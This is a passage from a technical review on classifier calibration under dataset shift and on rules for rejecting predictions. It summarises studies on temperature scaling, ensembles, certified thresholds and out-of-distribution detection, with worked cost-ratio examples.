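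Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error under mild distortion, but the error rose significantly as distortion increased.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, which in the study by Ovadia and colleagues had the same design but different random starting values. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate and best calibrated of the methods tested under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. To check whether ensembles did well just because they had more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high distortion.

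Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for classifying handwritten digits. One method, which learned a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value, was the least accurate on ordinary images. But when they rotated or moved the digits, its confident predictions were more accurate than those of any other method. A team with a high cost ratio might therefore prefer it to a method that is more accurate overall.

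In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that newer designs were better calibrated than their predecessors and kept their calibration better under shift. These designs included the Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Accuracy and calibration seemed to be improving together. Later studies added natural shifts and medical images, and found that calibration depends heavily on how a network is trained.

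### Model size, pretraining and ensembles

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The shifts came from real differences between datasets, such as new mammography machines, eye photographs from other countries, wildlife cameras in new places and tissue slides with different staining. In four of the tasks, the class proportions also changed.

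Some of the networks started from random parameter values, and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. The pretrained networks were better calibrated on both source and target data, whichever recalibration method the researchers used.

Since foundation models are usually large, Roschewitz and colleagues also looked at size separately. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased. A pretrained Vision Transformer was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the improvement came from pretraining and not from size. This supports the suggestion that pretraining protected GPT-3 in the review experiments, although a result about images may not hold for text.

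The study also helps settle a disagreement about ensembles, which some earlier researchers had found no better calibrated than their members. Roschewitz and colleagues combined three models at a time and found that this improved calibration on target data with every recalibration method. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better on target data than calibrating the average, though the reverse was often true on source data.

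A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence when the models disagree. Suppose three calibrated models assign a class probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50. Their average is 0.82, so at k = 10 the ensemble rejects a case that two of its members would have accepted. Such disagreements are probably more common on unfamiliar data. On source data, averaging can leave the ensemble slightly underconfident, and fitting a temperature to the average would remove that useful underconfidence. The main drawback of an ensemble is that running five models takes about five times as much computation as running one.

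Training methods can improve calibration too. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1, and entropy regularisation penalises predictions that concentrate on one class. Without recalibration, networks trained with both had the lowest calibration error on target data in seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy, so a team that plans to recalibrate doesn't need these methods.

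### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

For single models, the most effective change was to add unrelated images to the source cases used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, including the medical ones. They gave each texture image the same target probability for every class, then fitted the temperature as usual.

These images raise the temperature. Suppose a ten-class network gives a texture photograph a confidence of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other classes. With equal target probabilities, the cross-entropy for this image is about 6.1, compared with 2.3 if every class had a probability of 0.1. A correct source prediction with a confidence of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss. A few confident predictions on texture images can therefore raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every input.

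A calibration set with about one unrelated texture image for every ten source images balanced source and target calibration well on most tasks. The textures didn't have to resemble the task or the expected shift. More elaborate recalibration methods, including one that sets a separate temperature for each image, were no better than ordinary temperature scaling once both used the texture images.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on source data, because a temperature high enough for changed images is too high for familiar ones. This can be worthwhile at high k, because rejecting a useful prediction loses at most 1 unit, while a confident error loses k. But the unrelated images contain no information about the size of the coming shift, so the extra caution may be too little or too much. For ensembles, adding unrelated images often made calibration worse on both source and target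 data.

### Newer networks that are underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively, so the newer network's miscalibration was easy to fix on source data.

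When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, the older networks' calibration error rose with the severity of the corruption, but the newer networks' error fell. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, ECE also fell for the newer networks, by 0.022 to 0.037, and rose for the older ones, by 0.016 to 0.051.

Under the shift, confidence rose relative to accuracy in all six networks, so even the newer ones did not lower their confidence enough. The newer networks started out underconfident, so the rise brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas the older networks became even more overconfident. The rise was also smaller in the newer networks, so they did have some advantage.

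The hardest test used ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool ResNet-50. The newer networks' calibration error stayed stable, while the older networks' error rose sharply. But ResNet-50 was itself one of the older networks, so the choice of images put it at a disadvantage, and ImageNet-V2 is a fairer comparison.

Hekler and colleagues then tested recalibration fitted only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It improved calibration under mild corruption but could worsen it under severe corruption. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. EVA's calibration also got worse on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Even under severe shift, the newer networks still had lower calibration errors than the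 older ones after recalibration.

More flexible recalibration methods had the same problem. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, beat temperature scaling on source data. Its advantage shrank as the shift grew, and in some severe cases it did worse than temperature scaling.

### How scaling can create overconfidence

Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of an underconfident network. For example, a two-class network might be right on 94% of the source cases where its confidence is 0.80. That confidence corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, but the true odds are about 16 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the network's odds, which raises its confidence to 0.94 and matches its accuracy on these cases.

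After a shift, suppose the network is right on only 85% of the cases that would have had a confidence of 0.80. The original confidence is still 5 percentage points too low, but the scaled confidence is 9 points too high. At k = 10, the threshold is 0.909. Without scaling, the team would reject these cases and get a value of zero. With scaling, it would accept them:

| Data | Share correct | Value per case without scaling | Value per case with scaling |
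|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 94% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Target | 85% | 0 | −0.65 |

Scaling is worthwhile here only if fewer than about a third of these cases come from the changed conditions. ConvNeXt's results on ImageNet-A match this example. Recalibration increased its calibration error, even though the model was still underconfident beforehand.

The team would have the same problem if it kept the original confidence and tuned the threshold on source data instead. It would choose a threshold of about 0.76, which accepts exactly the same cases. Both approaches rely too much on source accuracy. If a fitted temperature is below 1 and the team has no labelled target data, it may be safer to keep both the original confidence and the original threshold of k/(k + 1).

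For an overconfident network, the fitted temperature is above 1, so scaling lowers its confidence, though possibly not enough. In Hekler and colleagues' tests on changed images, temperature scaling fairly consistently helped ResNet and the older Vision Transformer but made little difference to the third older network, Swin Transformer.

### A different pattern on medical images

The newer networks' advantage did not carry over fully to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted two older networks (ResNet and the Vision Transformer) and two newer ones (ConvNeXt and BEiT) to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to 109,309 images. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which look for local patterns by moving small filters across an image. On all four tasks, they were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, so a network's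 type was a better guide to its performance than its age.

When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The improvement seen on corrupted ImageNet photographs disappeared. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from how developers trained the networks, particularly from pretraining on many similar images, and not from the designs. But they didn't vary design, pretraining and regularisation separately. The older Vision Transformer had also been pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, so pretraining alone can't explain why the newer networks behaved differently.

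ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error on the corrupted skin images, and Hekler and colleagues recommend it when calibration is important. It is a sensible candidate for a skin-cancer classifier, but its results on ordinary photographs don't show that its confidence will be reliable in a clinic.

### Recalibrating for the target data

Covariate shift doesn't always damage calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out exactly when a classifier's calibration stays the same, assuming that p(y|x) hasn't changed. For the predicted class, let r(x) be the true probability that the prediction for input x is correct. Calibration stays the same if, at every confidence level s,

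E_source[r(x) | confidence = s] = E_target[r(x) | confidence = s]

Source and target inputs can differ greatly, as long as predictions with the same confidence are equally accurate on both. Suppose half the source images with a confidence of 0.90 are easy ones that the classifier gets right 95% of the time, and half are hard ones that it gets right 85% of the time. Accuracy at that confidence is 90%, and it stays at 90% if the target images at that confidence have the same mix. If 80% of those target images are hard, accuracy falls to 87%. At k = 8, accepting these predictions gains 0.10 per case on the source data but loses 0.17 per case on the target data.

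Many earlier methods gave more weight to source cases that resemble the target data. This is unstable when some inputs are common in the target data but very rare in the source data, because a few source cases then get very large weights. Dong and colleagues instead penalise a network during training if source and target cases with similar confidence have different estimated chances of being correct. Their method needs target inputs but no target labels.

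They tested it on images of digits, training on two collections and holding out a third as the target. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The table gives the ECE for LeNet-5, a small network.

| Target data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source data | Dong and colleagues' method | Calibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
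| MNIST | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| USPS | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.081 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.215 | 0.010 |

Temperature scaling on source data hardly changed the error. The new method removed roughly two-thirds of it, but calibration with target labels did far better. The new method needs the true class probabilities for target images, which it estimates with an extra output layer trained on source labels. If that layer is wrong about street photographs, the penalty may be wrong too. The method also assumes pure covariate shift, so it can't handle concept shift and usually can't handle label shift.

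Better calibration also can't make a classifier useful if it is rarely right. Another network in the study, DenseNet-40, had an ECE of 0.808 on SVHN before recalibration. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, the network was right on less than 20% of images. With accurate confidence, it would avoid doing harm at high k by rejecting almost every image, which would make it nearly useless.

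### Language models outside their training tasks

A language model can state its confidence as a number in its written answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to do this on maths problems. Each model gave one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewarded the first estimate for matching the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second for matching whether that answer was correct.

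The researchers then used the second estimate to measure calibration on the maths problems and three other sets of questions. GPQA contains difficult science questions, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge. The table gives the ECE, along with that of a comparison model rewarded for correct answers but not for accurate confidence.

| Questions | 7B, rewarded only for correct answers | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, CALIBER |
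|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.399 |

CALIBER greatly reduced overconfidence outside maths, but the smaller model's ECE was still about three times as high on GPQA as on the maths problems, and ten times as high on SimpleQA. The larger model was much better calibrated than the smaller one on GPQA but worse on the two factual sets, so size had no consistent effect. The maths figures probably make calibration look slightly better than it is, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each model to report.

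*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration was best early in training or fine-tuning. As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, further training made models slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. The paper's method therefore keeps an early version of the model and penalises the final version if its predictions move too far from the early version's.

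They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on easy school science questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, its ECE was 0.065 on similar questions, 0.183 on harder science questions and 0.254 on common-sense questions. Their method lowered these figures to 0.017, 0.093 and 0.125, but it also lowered accuracy on the harder science questions from 79.8% to 77.6%.

The shift caused only part of the increase in ECE from 0.065 to 0.183. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary model directly on the harder questions, its ECE on them was still 0.172, so most of the error came from the difficulty of the questions. Shift made more of a difference with the new method, where ECE on the harder questions was 0.036 after training on them and 0.093 after training on the easy ones.

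The labels used for recalibration can cause problems too. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, but a dataset may record only the majority answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that temperatures fitted to majority answers left language models more confident than the spread of human opinion justified. The effect was much smaller for photographs. The language result somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the test questions were chosen to be ambiguous, while the majority-answer temperatures were fitted on more typical questions. If qualified people would disagree about a case, a team should decide what counts as an error before it measures calibration.

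### Calibration above the threshold

Most of these studies compare methods by their ECE over all cases, but only accepted predictions can cause harm. The example below compares two invented classifiers on 1,000 target cases each, at k = 10. Each accepts the 300 cases where its confidence exceeds 0.909.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 700 rejected cases: average confidence / share correct | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
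| 300 accepted cases: average confidence / share correct | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| ECE with these two groups as bins | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Value | 0.201 | −0.096 |

Model D has less than half the calibration error of Model C, but D is harmful because all of its error is above the threshold. C's errors are all below the threshold, where they can at most cause it to reject some predictions worth accepting.

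The value formula shows how much overconfidence a classifier can tolerate. Let c̄ be the average confidence of the accepted predictions and g the amount by which it exceeds their accuracy. Then

V = (1 − ρ)(1 + k)(c̄ − k/(k + 1) − g)

and the classifier is harmful if g is larger than c̄ − k/(k + 1). At k = 100, even an average accepted confidence of 0.997 leaves room for only 0.7 percentage points of overconfidence.

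Coverage is often small at such a high threshold, which makes harmful errors even harder to see in the ECE. If a classifier accepts 5% of cases and is overconfident by 2 points on them, those cases add only 0.001 to the ECE. But at k = 100 and an average accepted confidence of 0.997, the classifier's value would be about −0.066.

Calibration errors can also cancel out within a bin. If a team uses 15 bins of equal width, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so at k = 100 it contains both accepted and rejected predictions. Suppose 900 predictions in this bin have a confidence of 0.95 and 864 of them are correct, while 100 have a confidence of 0.995 and 91 are correct. The bin's average confidence is 0.9545 and its accuracy is 0.955, so its measured calibration error is close to zero. But the classifier accepts only the 100 predictions at 0.995, where the 9 errors lose 900 units and the 91 correct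 answers gain 91.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It wouldn't reveal this problem either, because the two groups are in the same bin. ECE can also be low when confidence is nearly constant, as in the earlier example where every case had a confidence of 0.9. One of the 30-billion-parameter models that Finlay and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.023 on maths problems, but its AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was only 0.508.

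A team should therefore measure calibration on labelled target cases whose confidence is above the threshold it plans to use. It should compare average confidence with the share of predictions that are correct, and keep the sign of the difference, because only overconfidence causes harm. It should also check the predictions just above the threshold separately, because a good average can hide losses there, as it did for Model A. If each predicted class has its own threshold, the team should check each class separately.

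If the accepted predictions are overconfident, the team can recalibrate on some of the labelled target cases and repeat the check on others. A single temperature fitted to all the cases may still leave an error above the threshold, because the fit also depends on the rejected cases. The same check can help a team choose between models, or between a single model and an ensemble. At k = 10, a team using it would choose Model C over Model D despite C's higher ECE.

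## Setting the rules for rejecting predictions

A team that knows its cost ratio k still has to decide which predictions to accept. The simplest method, a direct threshold, is to accept a prediction if its confidence is above k/(k + 1), the point where its expected value is zero. This needs no labels, but it works only if confidence roughly matches accuracy for predictions above the threshold.

Tuning a threshold doesn't require calibrated scores. The team tries many thresholds on labelled validation cases and keeps the one with the highest value. The method only requires that correct predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones, so it also works for scores that aren't probabilities. Liang and colleagues propose two such scores, inspired by the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. A gap of 2 can't be compared with k/(k + 1), so a team using one of these scores has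 to tune its threshold. If the validation set is small, though, the chosen threshold may have come out best partly by luck.

To certify a threshold, the team calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions, allowing for luck in the sample, and uses the threshold only if the bound is low enough. Value is positive when this error rate is below 1/(k + 1), so the natural limit at k = 10 is 9.1%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "bounded-improvement model" for finding the highest coverage within an error limit. Its bounded-abstention model instead minimizes the error rate while keeping coverage above a fixed minimum, which may suit a team whose staff can handle only so many rejected cases. The team can set that threshold from the distribution of confidence alone, but doing so doesn't prevent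 it from accepting harmful predictions.

### What happens when the validation data come from the source

The example below uses an invented classifier with four levels of confidence and k = 10. The target data have the same number of cases at each level as the source data, but the classifier makes more errors on them.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors on source data | Errors on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
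| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.88 | 200 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 100 |

The team sets each threshold using only the source data.

| Method | Confidence levels accepted | Value on source data | Value on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.336 | −0.236 |
| Tuned | 0.99 | 0.356 | 0.048 |
| Certified | 0.99, 0.95, 0.88 | 0.228 | −0.652 |

The direct threshold fails because the classifier is overconfident. It was already slightly overconfident on the source data, where 10% of predictions at 0.95 were wrong, and the shift made this much worse. Tuning corrected for the overconfidence on the source data by rejecting those predictions, but it could not account for the error rate at 0.99 rising from 1% to 8% after the shift.

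The certified threshold does worst, although it comes with a guarantee. On the source data, 6.5% of its accepted predictions are wrong, and the upper bound on that rate is about 8.7%, just within the limit. On the target data, the error rate is 16.5%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. The method also uses nearly all of its allowed errors to accept more predictions, which leaves little margin if the distribution shifts.

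A better use of the bound is to check a tuned threshold. Accepting only the predictions at 0.99 gives the highest source value, and its upper bound is about 2.8%. But tuning isn't always the most cautious method. When a network is underconfident on source data, as in the earlier temperature-scaling example, tuning lowers the threshold below k/(k + 1), which can make the network harmful after a shift.

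### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The usual way to certify a threshold is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives an upper limit on an error rate from a count of errors. The calculation has five steps:

1. Fix the classifier, the score and the threshold before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Count the accepted calibration cases, m, and the errors among them, e.
3. Choose δ, the chance of getting a bound that is too low. A common choice is 5%.
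4. Find the error rate U at which e or fewer errors in m cases would have a probability of exactly δ.
5. Use the threshold only if U is no higher than the error limit.

In step 4, U is the solution of

Σ C(m, i) U^i (1 − U)^(m − i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to e

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of m. Software finds it as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and m − e. If there are no errors, the formula simplifies to U = 1 − δ^(1/m). The logic is that if the true error rate were above U, a result this good would happen less than δ of the time.

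Model A, the routing classifier, got 18 of its 600 accepted requests wrong, an error rate of 3%. With δ = 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.4%. This is below the break-even error rate at k = 10 (9.1%) and at k = 20 (4.8%), but not at k = 30 (3.2%). At k = 30, the measured value is positive, but the company can't rule out harm even on data like its test set.

The bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A team that tries many thresholds will probably find one that looks good by chance, so it has to divide δ by the number it tries (the Bonferroni correction). If the company had tried 20 thresholds, it would use δ = 0.25% for each. Model A's bound would rise to about 5.5%, and the company could no longer certify the model at k = 20.

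*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with bringing this kind of guarantee to deep networks, for a single error limit chosen in advance. Newer methods extend it to other measures of loss.

### What ShiftGuard could certify

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested certified thresholds on a single network trained on CIFAR-10. The network was right on 92.9% of 10,000 test images. The study compared five scores for deciding which predictions to accept:

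- confidence
- entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes
- distance, which compares the network's internal description of an image with the average for the predicted class
- a combination of confidence and entropy
- a combination of all three signals

Gogulapati tried 21 thresholds for each score with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration labels. That makes 315 rules, so each bound used δ = 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. The table shows the share of test images accepted by the thresholds certified for an error rate of at most 5%, the break-even rate at k = 19.

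| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| All three signals | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Because of this bound, 250 labels were barely enough. To certify a 5% limit at this δ, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. The entropy rule covered about 71% of test images, which corresponds to about 177 of the 250 calibration images, so it must have made no errors on them. Its error rate on the test set at that coverage was roughly 0.6%. A classifier with that error rate would get 177 images in a row right only about a third of the time, so the certificate depended partly on luck. The distance score had an error rate of 2.2% at 70% coverage, so it would be likely to make about four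 errors on the calibration images it accepted, far too many to certify.

With 1,000 labels, the entropy rule accepted 846 calibration images, and the classifier got 15 of them wrong. The upper bound on the rule's error rate was 4.0%, while its error rate on the test set was 2.05%. Without the correction for comparing 315 rules, the bound would have been about 2.7%. A team that compares fewer scores and thresholds can therefore certify a lower error rate from the same labels.

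More labels didn't necessarily increase the result's value, because Gogulapati's procedure chose the highest certified coverage. The next table uses the study's error counts to calculate value at k = 19.

| Coverage | Entropy | Distance | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.484 | 0.404 | 0.432 |
| 70% | 0.614 | 0.386 | 0.478 |
| 80% | 0.604 | 0.262 | 0.458 |
| 90% | 0.338 | −0.022 | 0.328 |

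The entropy rule had a value of 0.500 when certified with 1,000 labels and about 0.61 when certified with 250. The extra labels allowed the procedure to accept more predictions, but at this cost ratio those additional predictions did more harm than good.

### Why distance didn't help

Adding distance to confidence and entropy made errors harder to detect. AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones fell from 0.924 to 0.881, and distance alone scored 0.822. The decline was greatest among the predictions ranked most reliable. The 5,000 predictions ranked most reliable by entropy included 8 errors, while the top 5,000 by all three signals included 34.

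Gogulapati offers three possible explanations but didn't test them. Distance may mostly duplicate the information in confidence. Logistic regression, which was used to combine the signals, may also be part of the problem, because it estimates the probability of an error and isn't designed to rank predictions. Most predictions had a confidence close to 1, so even small random differences in distance could reorder them. Finally, the distance measure was crude, since it ignored correlations between features and used only one average per class.

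The study trained one network once and, despite its name, used no shifted data. Distance might be more useful on unfamiliar inputs, where confidence can fail. But the results show that an extra signal can reduce value on familiar inputs, so a team should test whether a signal helps before including it.

### Rejecting out-of-distribution inputs

A separate detector can flag inputs unlike the training data. It scores how unusual each input is, often by its distance from training cases, and rejects inputs that score above a cutoff. The team then has to decide how this score should affect the classifier's confident predictions.

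Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for a mixture of familiar inputs and out-of-distribution inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Their cost-based model uses four losses:

- ℓ, the loss from a prediction on a familiar input, which is 0 if correct and 1 if wrong in the simplest case
- ε₁, the loss from rejecting a familiar input
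- ε₂, the loss from making a prediction on an out-of-distribution input
- ε₃, the loss from rejecting an out-of-distribution input

Let π be the share of inputs that are out of distribution. For an input x, let r(x) be the expected loss of the best prediction if x is familiar. Let g(x) be the density of x among out-of-distribution inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. The best rule accepts the prediction if

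r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε₁

The rule comes from comparing the expected loss of accepting an input x with that of rejecting it. The loss from accepting is r(x) if x is familiar and ε₂ if it isn't, while the loss from rejecting is ε₁ if x is familiar and ε₃ if it isn't. Weighting each loss by how common x is in the corresponding group and rearranging gives the rule.

The rule combines the two scores because both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs can cause a loss. r(x) measures the risk of misclassifying a familiar input, but it assumes that the true class is one of the classifier's classes. The second term accounts for the chance that it isn't, which is higher when g(x) is large and when out-of-distribution inputs are common.

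To use the rule with a cost ratio, measure every loss relative to a correct answer and divide by k + 1. A wrong prediction then costs 1, as does any prediction on an out-of-distribution input, and every rejection costs 1/(k + 1). The rule becomes

r(x) + k/(k + 1) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < 1/(k + 1)

Suppose k = 10 and 2% of requests to the routing company concern a department missing from the classifier's list. The limit is then 0.091, and the weight on g(x) is 0.0186.

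| Request | r(x) | g(x) | Combined score | Decision | Expected value if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.047 | Accept | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.123 | Reject | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.084 | Accept | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.124 | Reject | −0.36 |

A cutoff on r(x) alone can't produce these decisions, because request 3 is accepted despite having a higher risk of error than request 2, which is rejected. A cutoff on g(x) alone can't either, because request 1 is accepted despite being more unusual than request 4, which is rejected. The combined rule is equivalent to accepting a prediction when its overall chance of being correct, allowing for the chance that the true class is missing, is above k/(k + 1).

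Franc and colleagues also consider teams that can't put a number on every loss. Such a team could set the minimum share of familiar inputs and the maximum share of out-of-distribution inputs to accept, then minimise errors on the familiar inputs it accepts. The best score is again r(x) plus a multiple of g(x), and the team chooses the multiple to meet its limits.

In a simulation with three classes, each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of out-of-distribution ones. The ideal error detector couldn't meet these limits because it accepted too many out-of-distribution inputs. With the ideal out-of-distribution detector, the classifier made errors on 15.7% of the accepted familiar inputs. The best combination of the two detectors lowered this to 13.3%.

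Nobody knows g(x) or π exactly, so the team has to replace g(x) with a detector's score and choose that score's weight using examples of unusual inputs, which may not resemble the ones that appear later.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss errors on familiar ones, such as the 708 test images that ShiftGuard's network got wrong. Among these, it classified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs.

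Unusual inputs can also be easy to classify. Suppose a skin classifier is right on 96% of images from a new camera. At k = 10, accepting these predictions gains 0.56 per image on average, and a detector that rejects every image from that camera loses this gain.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the usual detectors are unsuitable even for finding unusual inputs, because they rely on classifiers trained only to tell known classes apart. Low confidence means that an input is hard to assign to one known class, but an input from a new class may land far from every decision boundary and get high confidence. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) adds that people use "uncertainty" for at least three quantities: how likely the classifier is to be wrong, how unfamiliar the input is, and how reproducible the detector's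 verdict is.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging some unusual inputs even when the classifier gets them right, because a prediction that is right by coincidence isn't trustworthy. The value formula supports this for individual lucky answers. If a classifier is right on only half of badly smeared images, accepting its predictions on them loses an average of 4.5 units per image at k = 10. But if it is reliably right on a whole group of unusual images, rejecting those predictions reduces total value and prevents few errors.

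A team can set a rejection rule without identifying the type of shift. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes every kind of shift by how it changes two distributions, one for inputs the classifier gets right and one for inputs it gets wrong. Ranking inputs by the ratio of these two densities is the same as ranking them by the chance of a correct answer, on which the classifier's value depends. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) uses a different ratio, which compares the real data with an idealised distribution on which the model performs well. With an ideal classifier, one version of this method reduces to Chow's rule. Both approaches still need data that show where the classifier will be wrong after the shift.

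### Comparing scores and detectors

No rejection score has been best in every setting. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 rejection methods for neural networks on 44 datasets of images and tables, and also tested them on out-of-distribution inputs. Some methods train the network with an extra "reject" class, some train a separate output to select predictions, and others apply a threshold to an ordinary network's scores. Most differences between methods weren't statistically significant, and the best method depended on what the user wanted.

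*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that elaborate scores rarely beat ordinary confidence at finding errors. In a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift, no single score was best across all settings. Ordinary confidence is therefore the natural baseline, though it may not be good enough. Rabanser and Papernot found that methods that can reorder predictions, such as combining several models or using richer information about each input, improved selective classifiers more than recalibration did.

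Franc and colleagues tested combined scores on real images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as one of the out-of-distribution sets. KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images, was better than confidence at separating the two datasets, with an AUROC of 0.896 compared with 0.871. When each method accepted 80% of the familiar images, the error rates among them were as follows:

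| Score | Error rate among accepted familiar images |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.676% |
| KNN | 0.665% |
| VIM, another detector | 1.232% |
| Confidence and KNN | 0.652% |
| Confidence and VIM | 0.676% |

The best combination beat KNN by only about one error per 8,000 accepted images, and adding VIM to confidence didn't reduce errors. The paper's procedure also chooses each combination's weight on the same examples it uses to measure the result, so a combination can hardly do worse than either of its parts in this test, though it might on new data.

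Detection can be much harder when the inputs belong to familiar classes but conditions have changed. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested scores for detecting time series recorded under new operating conditions. Classifier confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.528, barely better than chance. A score based on distance from typical training patterns reached 0.666, but at a cutoff that caught 95% of the changed inputs, it also rejected 71.9% of the familiar ones. If 100 of 1,000 inputs came from changed conditions, this detector would accept only about 258 inputs in total.

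A detector that performs well on average can still fail badly on some kinds of data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 kinds of image data and found that their rankings didn't carry over from one kind to another. Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to class averages while allowing for correlated features, had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet. Another detector, NegLabel, had the best worst-case result but did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

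*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the confidence threshold is guaranteed not to lower the accuracy of accepted predictions if and only if, for any two confidence levels a < b, predictions between a and b are on average no more accurate than those above b. A shift can break this condition, so raising the threshold may not be enough to deal with it. For example, if a broken camera produces images that the classifier always labels "harmless mole" with 0.99 confidence, a higher threshold will keep these predictions and reject less confident ones first, even if they are more accurate.

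Doku tested the condition on film ratings. When confidence was based on the number of past ratings, raising the threshold failed to improve accuracy three times on data from a later period, as many times as with random rejection. Basing confidence on disagreement between several models, or on how recent the ratings were, reduced the failures to one or two. Even hundreds of ratings from a user are less informative if the user's tastes have since changed.

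Training a second classifier to recognise exceptional cases didn't solve the problem either. Doku defined these as cases where the original model had made large errors. The second classifier's AUROC fell from 0.71 on its training data to between 0.61 and 0.62 on shifted test data, because the cases that caused large errors had changed too.

### Guarantees under arbitrary covariate shift

Some rejection rules have guarantees that hold however much the inputs change. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, where P and Q are the source and target distributions of inputs. The learner needs labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. PQ learning assumes that the relation between input and class is the same in both distributions and, in the basic version, that some classifier in a known family is always right.

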